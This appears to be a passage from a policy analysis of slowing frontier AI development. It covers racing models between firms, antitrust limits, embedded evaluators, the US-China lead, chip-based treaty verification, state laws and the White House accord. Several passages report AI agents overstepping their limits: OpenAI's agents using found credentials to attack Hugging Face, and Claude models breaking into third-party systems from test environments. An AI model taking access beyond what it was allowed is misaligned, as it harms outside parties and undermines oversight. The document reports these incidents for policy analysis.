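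**A temporary pause may become permanent.** The draft treaty is the most vulnerable to this because one of its conditions for ending the pause is agreement among experts. Nobody can fully test a method for aligning superintelligence without building it, so opponents of AI could always say that the evidence was incomplete. The treaty accepts the risk of a very long halt on the grounds that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. A legislature unwilling to go that far could make a pause expire unless it voted to renew it.

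The greater danger with pauses that companies impose on themselves is that they end too soon. OpenAI chose its own conditions for ending its pause in September and decided when it had met them, while its competitors kept working.

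## Rivalry, coordination and verification

A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that carry on, and is still exposed to the danger those rivals create. Companies may still slow down together if each expects the others to do the same and can check that they have. American competition law makes such an agreement risky, so companies would probably need government support. Coordination between countries has barely begun. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but not to limit how fast they develop AI.

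### A race between two firms

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race in more detail and finds that self-interested firms can sometimes hold back without a government forcing them.

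Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), which they can change at any time. The more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's readiness, rises at a fixed speed *g* below full speed. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold, and the hazard rate stays level or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

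Until then, each firm earns

profit = e^(α*A* − β*B*)

where *A* is its own capability, *B* is its rival's, and α is larger than β. A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In "racing," both firms always go at full speed. In "pacing," firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold advance exactly as fast as safety does. If one firm is ahead, the other hurries to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait.

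### When pacing can last

A hazard reduces the value of future profits much as a discount rate does, so firms weigh it against the extra growth that racing brings. If the hazard is the same at any height above the threshold, there are three possibilities:

- **Only racing** lasts if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the extra growth both firms get when they race together instead of pacing together.
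- **Either racing or pacing** can last if the hazard is between that value and (1 − *g*)α.
- **Only pacing** lasts if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is the extra growth a firm gets from racing when its rival races anyway.

For example, suppose a firm's profit doubles in a year if it alone races, falls by 40% if only its rival races, and grows by 20% if both race. The formulas then give these yearly chances of disaster:

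| Speed of safety progress, compared with full speed | Pacing becomes possible at | Racing stops being stable above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% a year | 41% a year |
| 50% | 9% a year | 29% a year |
| 90% | 2% a year | 7% a year |

Below the first value, the firms earn more if they all race than if they all pace themselves, even allowing for the danger. They are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and permission to coordinate would not slow them down. The public could still want them to slow down, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

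In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm has a small lead. If racing is worth 100 to it, slowing down is worth 98 when its rival keeps racing, but 107 when the rival catches up and then slows down too. Public commitments could therefore matter even if nobody can enforce them, as long as they change what rivals expect.

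Faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favor pacing. Patience also favors pacing if the hazard grows with the gap between the frontier and the safety threshold, because the worst danger then comes late in the race. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it races on. Firms are therefore more likely to agree to pace before a large gap opens.

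### Hidden models

A company's rivals may not know what its unreleased models can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before each firm can see the other's progress. A firm that breaks an agreement can race unseen during the delay. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half of full speed, that firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond.

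In the example above, with safety at half speed and future profits discounted at 25% a year, at a 10% yearly risk pacing lasts only if the firms see each other's progress within about four months. At a 15% risk, they can tolerate a delay of about 21 months. If the delay is longer than they can tolerate, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer to pace but neither can trust the other to do so.

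The model leaves out several things that could make pacing harder. Its firms know how dangerous the race is, whereas real estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from a few percent to 75%. A company that thinks the risk is low may race even if its rival would rather pace. In reality there are also more than two developers, and a third could ignore an agreement between the first two. The top speed in the model never rises, which rules out recursive self-improvement that could turn a few months of hidden development into a much larger lead. Finally, every disaster in the model ruins both firms, and they would be less deterred by an accident that mostly hurt other people.

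The model also leaves out some ways to make pacing easier. In it, firms cannot speed up safety research, and governments cannot punish a firm that breaks its promise.

### Why companies can't simply agree

Companies that agreed to pace AI development together would normally write down what each must do, how the others can check, and what happens to a company that cheats. In the United States, that document could become evidence against them, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing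 products.

The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause similar work. The scheme has several versions:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Weakness as a way to slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
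| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor | Intermediate | One company's failed test still halts another's work, which looks like coordination |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High | May not survive a lawsuit |

The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

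A court might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected this. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the companies' dealings. But a company would still face years of litigation and possible triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

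The same uncertainty could discourage more modest cooperation, such as joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance, and they have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Congress could also create an exemption for safety work, perhaps modeled on the existing one for sharing cybersecurity information, as an earlier Lawfare article suggested. The clearest solution would be a law that required developers to stop at certain thresholds, because developers who stopped to comply with it would not be conspiring. It would also help where Fudenberg and Koh's firms would rather race, since a large enough penalty would make racing less profitable.

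This is why Amodei says some of the coordination in his plan needs government support. Anthropic's six-week training delay and 14-day waiting period avoid the problem because the company adopted them on its own.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with roughly an employee's access to an AI company. In Amodei's plan, they would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its models and training. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable organization. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House accord had encouraged other companies to take similar steps.

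METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows the value and limits of this kind of access. METR could study internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help companies sustain pacing by shortening the delay before rivals learn about hidden progress. This works only if the rivals hear the findings. An evaluator might protect trade secrets by announcing only whether a company had stayed within an agreed limit. Every leading company would need evaluators, because if only Anthropic had them, its rivals could follow its progress without revealing their own.

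Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks voluntary monitoring would be more like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

Evaluators' pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earned a fifth of that for similar work would have a strong reason to seek a job at the company they were assessing. If they earned as much as Anthropic's employees, the money might come from funders with a stake in the company. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority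 METR has.

METR has shown some independence by saying publicly that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. But Karpf is right that METR cannot force Anthropic to give it access or to publish what it finds. A law could give evaluators both powers. It could also require a public agency to pay them with money from a levy on AI companies.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics suspect the leading companies want rules that protect their own position, a form of regulatory capture. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic and the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists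 similar complaints about the July statement, including that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

A joint slowdown could help an established company by preserving the current ranking of companies, and complicated rules could be harder for small companies to follow. A slowdown would also reduce the pressure to spend on research. If a limit on every company let Anthropic move a tenth of its compute from research to paying customers, the extra sales could cover its operating loss for the third quarter of 2026.

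The companies mainly reply that none of them can slow down alone. The July statement cites "intense competitive pressure." Amodei also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He argues that good practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top." He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it.

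Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A supporter could see this as a reason for companies to agree, and a critic as proof that the companies would sacrifice nothing.

A company can profit from a limit that also protects the public, so its motives don't show whether the limit is a good idea. The details of the rule are better evidence. A cap on the share of compute that goes to research favors companies with the most chips, because the same percentage allows them more research. A fixed limit on total research compute would restrict the largest companies more. California's SB 27 uses a percentage, but its cap applies only to developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research, so it would not burden most startups. The critics have the stronger case about who should decide, because even sincere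 companies have too much at stake to choose the limits and judge their own compliance.

### How far ahead is the United States?

In September, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*.

Most estimates put the American lead at several months. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), and the AI Futures Project estimates four to eight. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap to nine months.

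These figures do not show how long the United States could afford to slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate China's homegrown abilities from those that depend on the United States, such as abilities copied from American models or developed on smuggled chips. Chinese developers might therefore advance more slowly if American progress stopped. The time they would need is roughly

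time to catch up = lead ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

With a six-month lead, and speeds measured against the frontier's pace before the slowdown, the formula gives:

| Chinese speed during the slowdown | If American developers stop | If they slow to a third of their old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the old frontier pace | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half the old pace | 12 months | 36 months |
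| A third of the old pace | 18 months | Never |

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year, which implies that Chinese developers would move at about half the old pace if the United States halted. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) supports a similar figure. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this would make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese company would then move at 53% of the American one's speed.

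The 36 months in the table are probably too optimistic. Even if American developers slowed down, they would still produce new models for Chinese developers to copy, which would speed up Chinese progress. Reproducing known methods is also easier than discovering them, so Chinese developers might move faster until they caught up.

Parrack argues that America's real advantage over China is its compute, not its lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China put half of its compute into research, the United States could match that amount and still have 17 times as much compute as China left for other uses, since (9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17. It could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and security, then keep up with Chinese research using only part of its compute.

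China could respond by pooling its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. But a nine-to-one ratio means China has at most 10% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI alone had perhaps 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, so a pooled Chinese project would be roughly as large as the biggest American developer. It would be a serious competitor but would not be certain to pull ahead.

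Parrack adds that the United States might lose little progress by moving at a steadier pace. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. This argument is weaker than the one about compute, because a company could avoid some of those delays with better security while still moving as fast as possible.

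### Copying, theft and chips

A developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, training its own model on the stronger one's answers. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation particular attention because it may contribute a great deal to Chinese models and American companies could do more to prevent it. The essay *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, the United States could slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty by slowing its own. The essay calls this speculation and notes that Chinese developers also invented techniques that American companies now use.

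Companies could hinder distillation by keeping their best models private. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, private models make pacing harder to sustain because rivals cannot see them. Embedded evaluators could partly resolve this conflict by reporting on a model's capability without letting anyone copy its answers.

Theft is a greater danger. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run the model without repeating the work, and the American lead might suddenly disappear. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, says companies are not on track to protect themselves against theft by a state.

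The US government can control access to chips more easily. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China. The controls would give the United States more room to slow down, but they give Beijing a reason to suspect that pacing would preserve American dominance. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook."

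An alliance of democracies would be easier to organize, but its limits would not bind China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that an AI-designed biological weapon or an AI system beyond human control would threaten people inside and outside the alliance. Still, an alliance could slow the countries that are ahead and work out rules that others might adopt later.

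### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts considered such steps important for preventing problems from escalating.

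Such a channel could help in an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. If runaway American agents broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help the victims stop the agents. But as late as November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

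Two days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its chip export controls just before the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

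None of these agreements limits the pace of AI development. The incident channel could still help later negotiations if both sides use it honestly, because each side would learn whether the other reports embarrassing accidents.

### How inspectors could check a treaty

Neither country would trust the other's word about its AI research. The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed verification plan. It focuses on chips because frontier training requires thousands of them and few companies can make them.

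1. **Find existing chips.** Governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence and data on electricity use. They could also demand inspections of suspicious sites and encourage whistleblowers.
2. **Track new chips.** Inspectors would follow them from the factory, so that nobody could divert them to a secret data center.
3. **Monitor their use.** Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to data centers. Later, tamper-resistant hardware on the chips could show whether they were training a new model or running an existing one.
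4. **Look for secret research.** Inspectors would interview researchers and examine permitted training runs. An unfamiliar method in one of those runs could be a sign of banned research elsewhere.

The United States and China would also gather their own evidence, so neither would have to rely entirely on an international agency.

The chip count could have small errors and still keep a country from reaching the frontier quickly, though not from breaking the treaty's rules. Suppose inspectors missed 3,000 H100s, about 1% of the computing power of the Colossus 1 data center. These chips would draw only about 2 megawatts, so electricity records might not reveal them. Running at half of full speed, they could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run in about eight days. But they would need more than ten years to repeat the training of Grok 4, unless secret research produced better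 methods.

Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which can look like serving customers. Inspectors who could see only that a chip was running a model might miss the training. If they could examine the code and data, they might also see trade secrets or military work, which neither government is likely to allow. Hardware that reports the type of work without revealing its content would help, but its designers would have to show that a government with physical possession of the chips could not tamper with it. The draft treaty leaves this hardware for its members to develop.

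A treaty that slowed AI without stopping it would be harder to verify. Both countries could keep large clusters and train strong models, so inspectors would have to measure how much compute each used for capability research. Having companies disclose how they use compute might provide a method, but an auditor with government backing at an American company has a much easier job than a foreign inspector in a Chinese data center.

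Verification also cannot stop a country from expelling the inspectors and openly resuming its work. Sanctions and other penalties take time, so they are more likely to work if the country is still far from a dangerous model when it leaves the agreement.

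## Laws, institutions and defenders

A treaty between rival powers would take years to negotiate, and ordinary laws are slow too. Legal scholars call the gap between the speed of a technology and the speed of its regulation the "pacing problem." Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert popularized the term in a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant argued that the gap exists because legislators write laws for a technology as it stands, and because legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to adapt.

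Legislating early is difficult because people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024, he thought detailed rules would probably miss the real dangers. By June 2026, he considered the dangers clear enough for binding rules and worried that the government's first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

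### How long the laws took

The table compares four laws with OpenAI's numbered models.

| Law | Proposed | Main duties begin | Time taken | Released in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | GPT-5 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Illinois's SB 315 | By early 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | About 1 year, or 2 to the first audits | GPT-6 Astra so far |
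| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | GPT-4 |

Version numbers are partly marketing, so the Epoch Capabilities Index is a useful check on them. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, a gain that takes about 21 months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If that gain counts as one generation, California's law took a little over half a generation and New York's took about one.

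The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules began to apply five days before GPT-5 came out, and the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the law's rules on high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, more than six and a half years after it first proposed the Act. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready.

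The American states look fast partly because the table leaves out failures. SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which a California senator introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Counted from the introduction of SB 1047, California took 23 months. Congress has still not passed a comparable law.

Passing a law does not always close the gap either. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points to a 2022 federal law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had not settled which incidents operators had to report.

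The state laws mostly require disclosure. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) states that New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

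Disclosure rules remain useful as AI advances because they apply to whatever model a company builds next. But they cannot stop an incident already under way. OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face's credentials on July 10 and lost their access on July 13. Even if OpenAI had noticed immediately, a report filed within 72 hours could have arrived as the attack ended. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

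### The White House accord

Governments can act faster by asking companies for promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

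1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training as well as released products, which fits the incidents that preceded it. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into third parties' systems from test environments, and Meta had disclosed its own testing incident.

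*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on December 3 each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date too.

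If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors about three months after signing, at least a year before the first audits in Illinois. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Each company also hires its own auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to check the company against.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no fine, and companies that never signed have made no commitments under it. The accord also does not limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord, however, governments might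 eventually turn the measures into law, and companies that already had auditors would find such a law easier to accept.

### Rules that change without a new law

Congress could instead pass one broad law and let an agency update the details. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. CAISI would evaluate frontier models before release and develop the evaluation methods, including ways to measure recursive self-improvement.

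Khan's clause-by-clause review of the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology found that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on the agency's staffing. If companies submitted ten models in a quarter and CAISI had time to evaluate four, the other six would be released without a finished evaluation.

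An agency with discretion can also come under the influence of the companies it regulates. CAISI would work out its methods with AI developers, who know more about frontier models than anyone in government. US administrative law limits this danger by requiring agencies to announce binding rules in advance, take public comments and give reasons. Following those steps takes away some of the speed that made the agency attractive.

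Compute thresholds show why updating matters. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By the estimate in the draft superintelligence treaty, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. A developer could then match a model at the threshold two years later with

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and the law would not cover the new model. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more companies above the threshold with models well behind the frontier. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without a new law. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

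Legislators could write a falling compute threshold into the law, for example by cutting it to a third every year. But if the compute needed for a given capability only halved each year, the threshold would be 3.4 times too low after three years (27 ÷ 8), and the law would cover many harmless models. An agency could correct this error if it had a good measure of capability.

### Liability

Liability law already applies to new technology. Courts can ask whether a company took reasonable care even if no legislator foresaw what it built. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees with both points.

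Liability gives companies too little incentive to avoid catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a tenth of the proper incentive to be careful. It would have no incentive from liability to avoid a catastrophe that left no functioning courts. Liability works better for frequent, limited harms, where victims can sue and companies can learn from the result.

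### Amodei's five principles

In his November 30 essay, Amodei set out what he thinks an AI safety law should contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
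2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private organizations would test every frontier model. The government could block releases, internal use and training if the risk was unacceptable, under a defined process that prevented arbitrary decisions.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on AI that improves AI.** A waiting period is his main example.
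5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

In September, Amodei suggested two options for the fifth principle, either limiting research compute or stopping models that reached certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. According to Parekh, he now prefers the latter because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a license to train. An agency could stop a training run even if no disaster was imminent.

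This goes much further than what Anthropic was proposing a few weeks earlier. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to legislators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill's main test would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

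"Imminent" is the most restrictive part of that test, because a half-trained model may be on course to become dangerous without posing a threat to anyone this month. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He also judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after similar complaints from safety advocates.

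Anthropic's requests have changed faster than Congress could have acted on them. The company supported transparency laws in 2025, mandatory testing with power to block releases in June 2026, and, by the end of November, power to block training. If Congress had quickly passed a transparency law, that law would already be out of date by Anthropic's standards.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November principles have been received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation, but Trump can veto it. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that a veto is likely and that enough Republicans are unlikely to vote to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate on safety. Londono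 (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the veto threat as a chance for a lighter law that both sides could accept, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Such a law would probably not require a license to train AI models.

### Should federal law override state law?

Congress also has to decide whether any federal bill will override, or preempt, state AI laws. Trump signed an order in 2025 to curtail state AI laws, but states led by both parties kept passing them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years. At the recent rate, the best models would gain about 42 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time, slightly more than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

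Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. Cost is a weaker objection to frontier safety laws than to most regulation, because these laws cover only a handful of very large companies. A better argument is that one state should not decide for the whole country. A company cannot train the same model at different speeds for different states, so a state limit on research, such as the one in California's SB 27, would in practice set the pace nationwide.

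Opponents reply that Congress has not set any pace itself. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic took a less definite position earlier in the year. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws.

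In June, the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* cited press reports that the White House might offer technology companies preemption in return for their support on online safety bills. R Street urged the companies to refuse.

Khan identifies a practical danger in OpenAI's version, which would copy the main state requirements into federal law and then override the states. Congress can override state laws in a day, but a federal agency needs years to develop tests, definitions and a supply of qualified auditors. If Congress overrides the state laws first, there may be no working rules until the agency is ready. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement is operating.

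### Can defenders keep up?

Society can adapt in ways other than passing laws. One of them, fixing software flaws, can be measured unusually directly because researchers count both the flaws people find and the flaws they fix.

More than 100,000 software flaws entered public records between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

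Defenders face about twice as many exploited flaws as last year, although the share of flaws exploited has held steady at 1.4%. That share of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, while the same share of last year's total would be fewer than 700. Defenders usually cannot tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose. The steady share is reassuring in that attackers have not become better at turning a typical flaw into an attack, but the figure for 2026 may rise because they have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn.

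After someone finds a flaw, the people who maintain the software have to confirm that it is real, then write and test a repair, and every user has to install the new version. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed.

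The true share may be higher, because some reports were probably recent and maintainers may repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Still, a gap this large suggests that AI has sped up discovery far more than repair. Well-staffed organizations can do better. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in one month than in any earlier full year. But much of the world's software depends on small teams or volunteers, who cannot increase their repairs that much.

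Slower AI progress would give these maintainers only limited help. Suppose researchers report 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers fix 200, so the backlog grows by 800. If slower progress halved the number of reports, the backlog would still grow by 300 a month, and the unreported flaws would remain in the software. A slowdown would protect users mainly by delaying stronger tools for attackers while maintainers fixed the flaws they already knew about.

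### Institutions as the bottleneck

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who are known for their skepticism about AI forecasts, argue that this kind of bottleneck is typical. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on capability. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025 and which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

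Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs quickly, but the drugs still have to go through clinical trials. Amodei disagrees with them about much else but makes the same point, and notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. They all want faster ways to test drugs.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI, whoever built the model. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on every developer aligning its models or on keeping the models out of the wrong hands. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they fault some of the industry's strongest critics for treating slower capability progress as the main way to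 keep people safe.

If they are right, a slowdown at the frontier would do less harm than its opponents fear. Hospitals, schools and businesses have not made full use of the models they already have, and a year without better ones would give them a chance to catch up. Delaying AI by a year would also delay new treatments by less than a year if clinical trials were holding those treatments back. But the benefits of a slowdown would be smaller too, because slow institutions already delay many of AI's harms, such as sudden job losses.

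The argument is weaker for dangers that do not depend on slow institutions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had adopted the model they ran on. Criminals do not need a regulator's approval to try a new tool. And if AI speeds up AI research, most of the speedup happens inside a few companies that are eager to adopt the technology.

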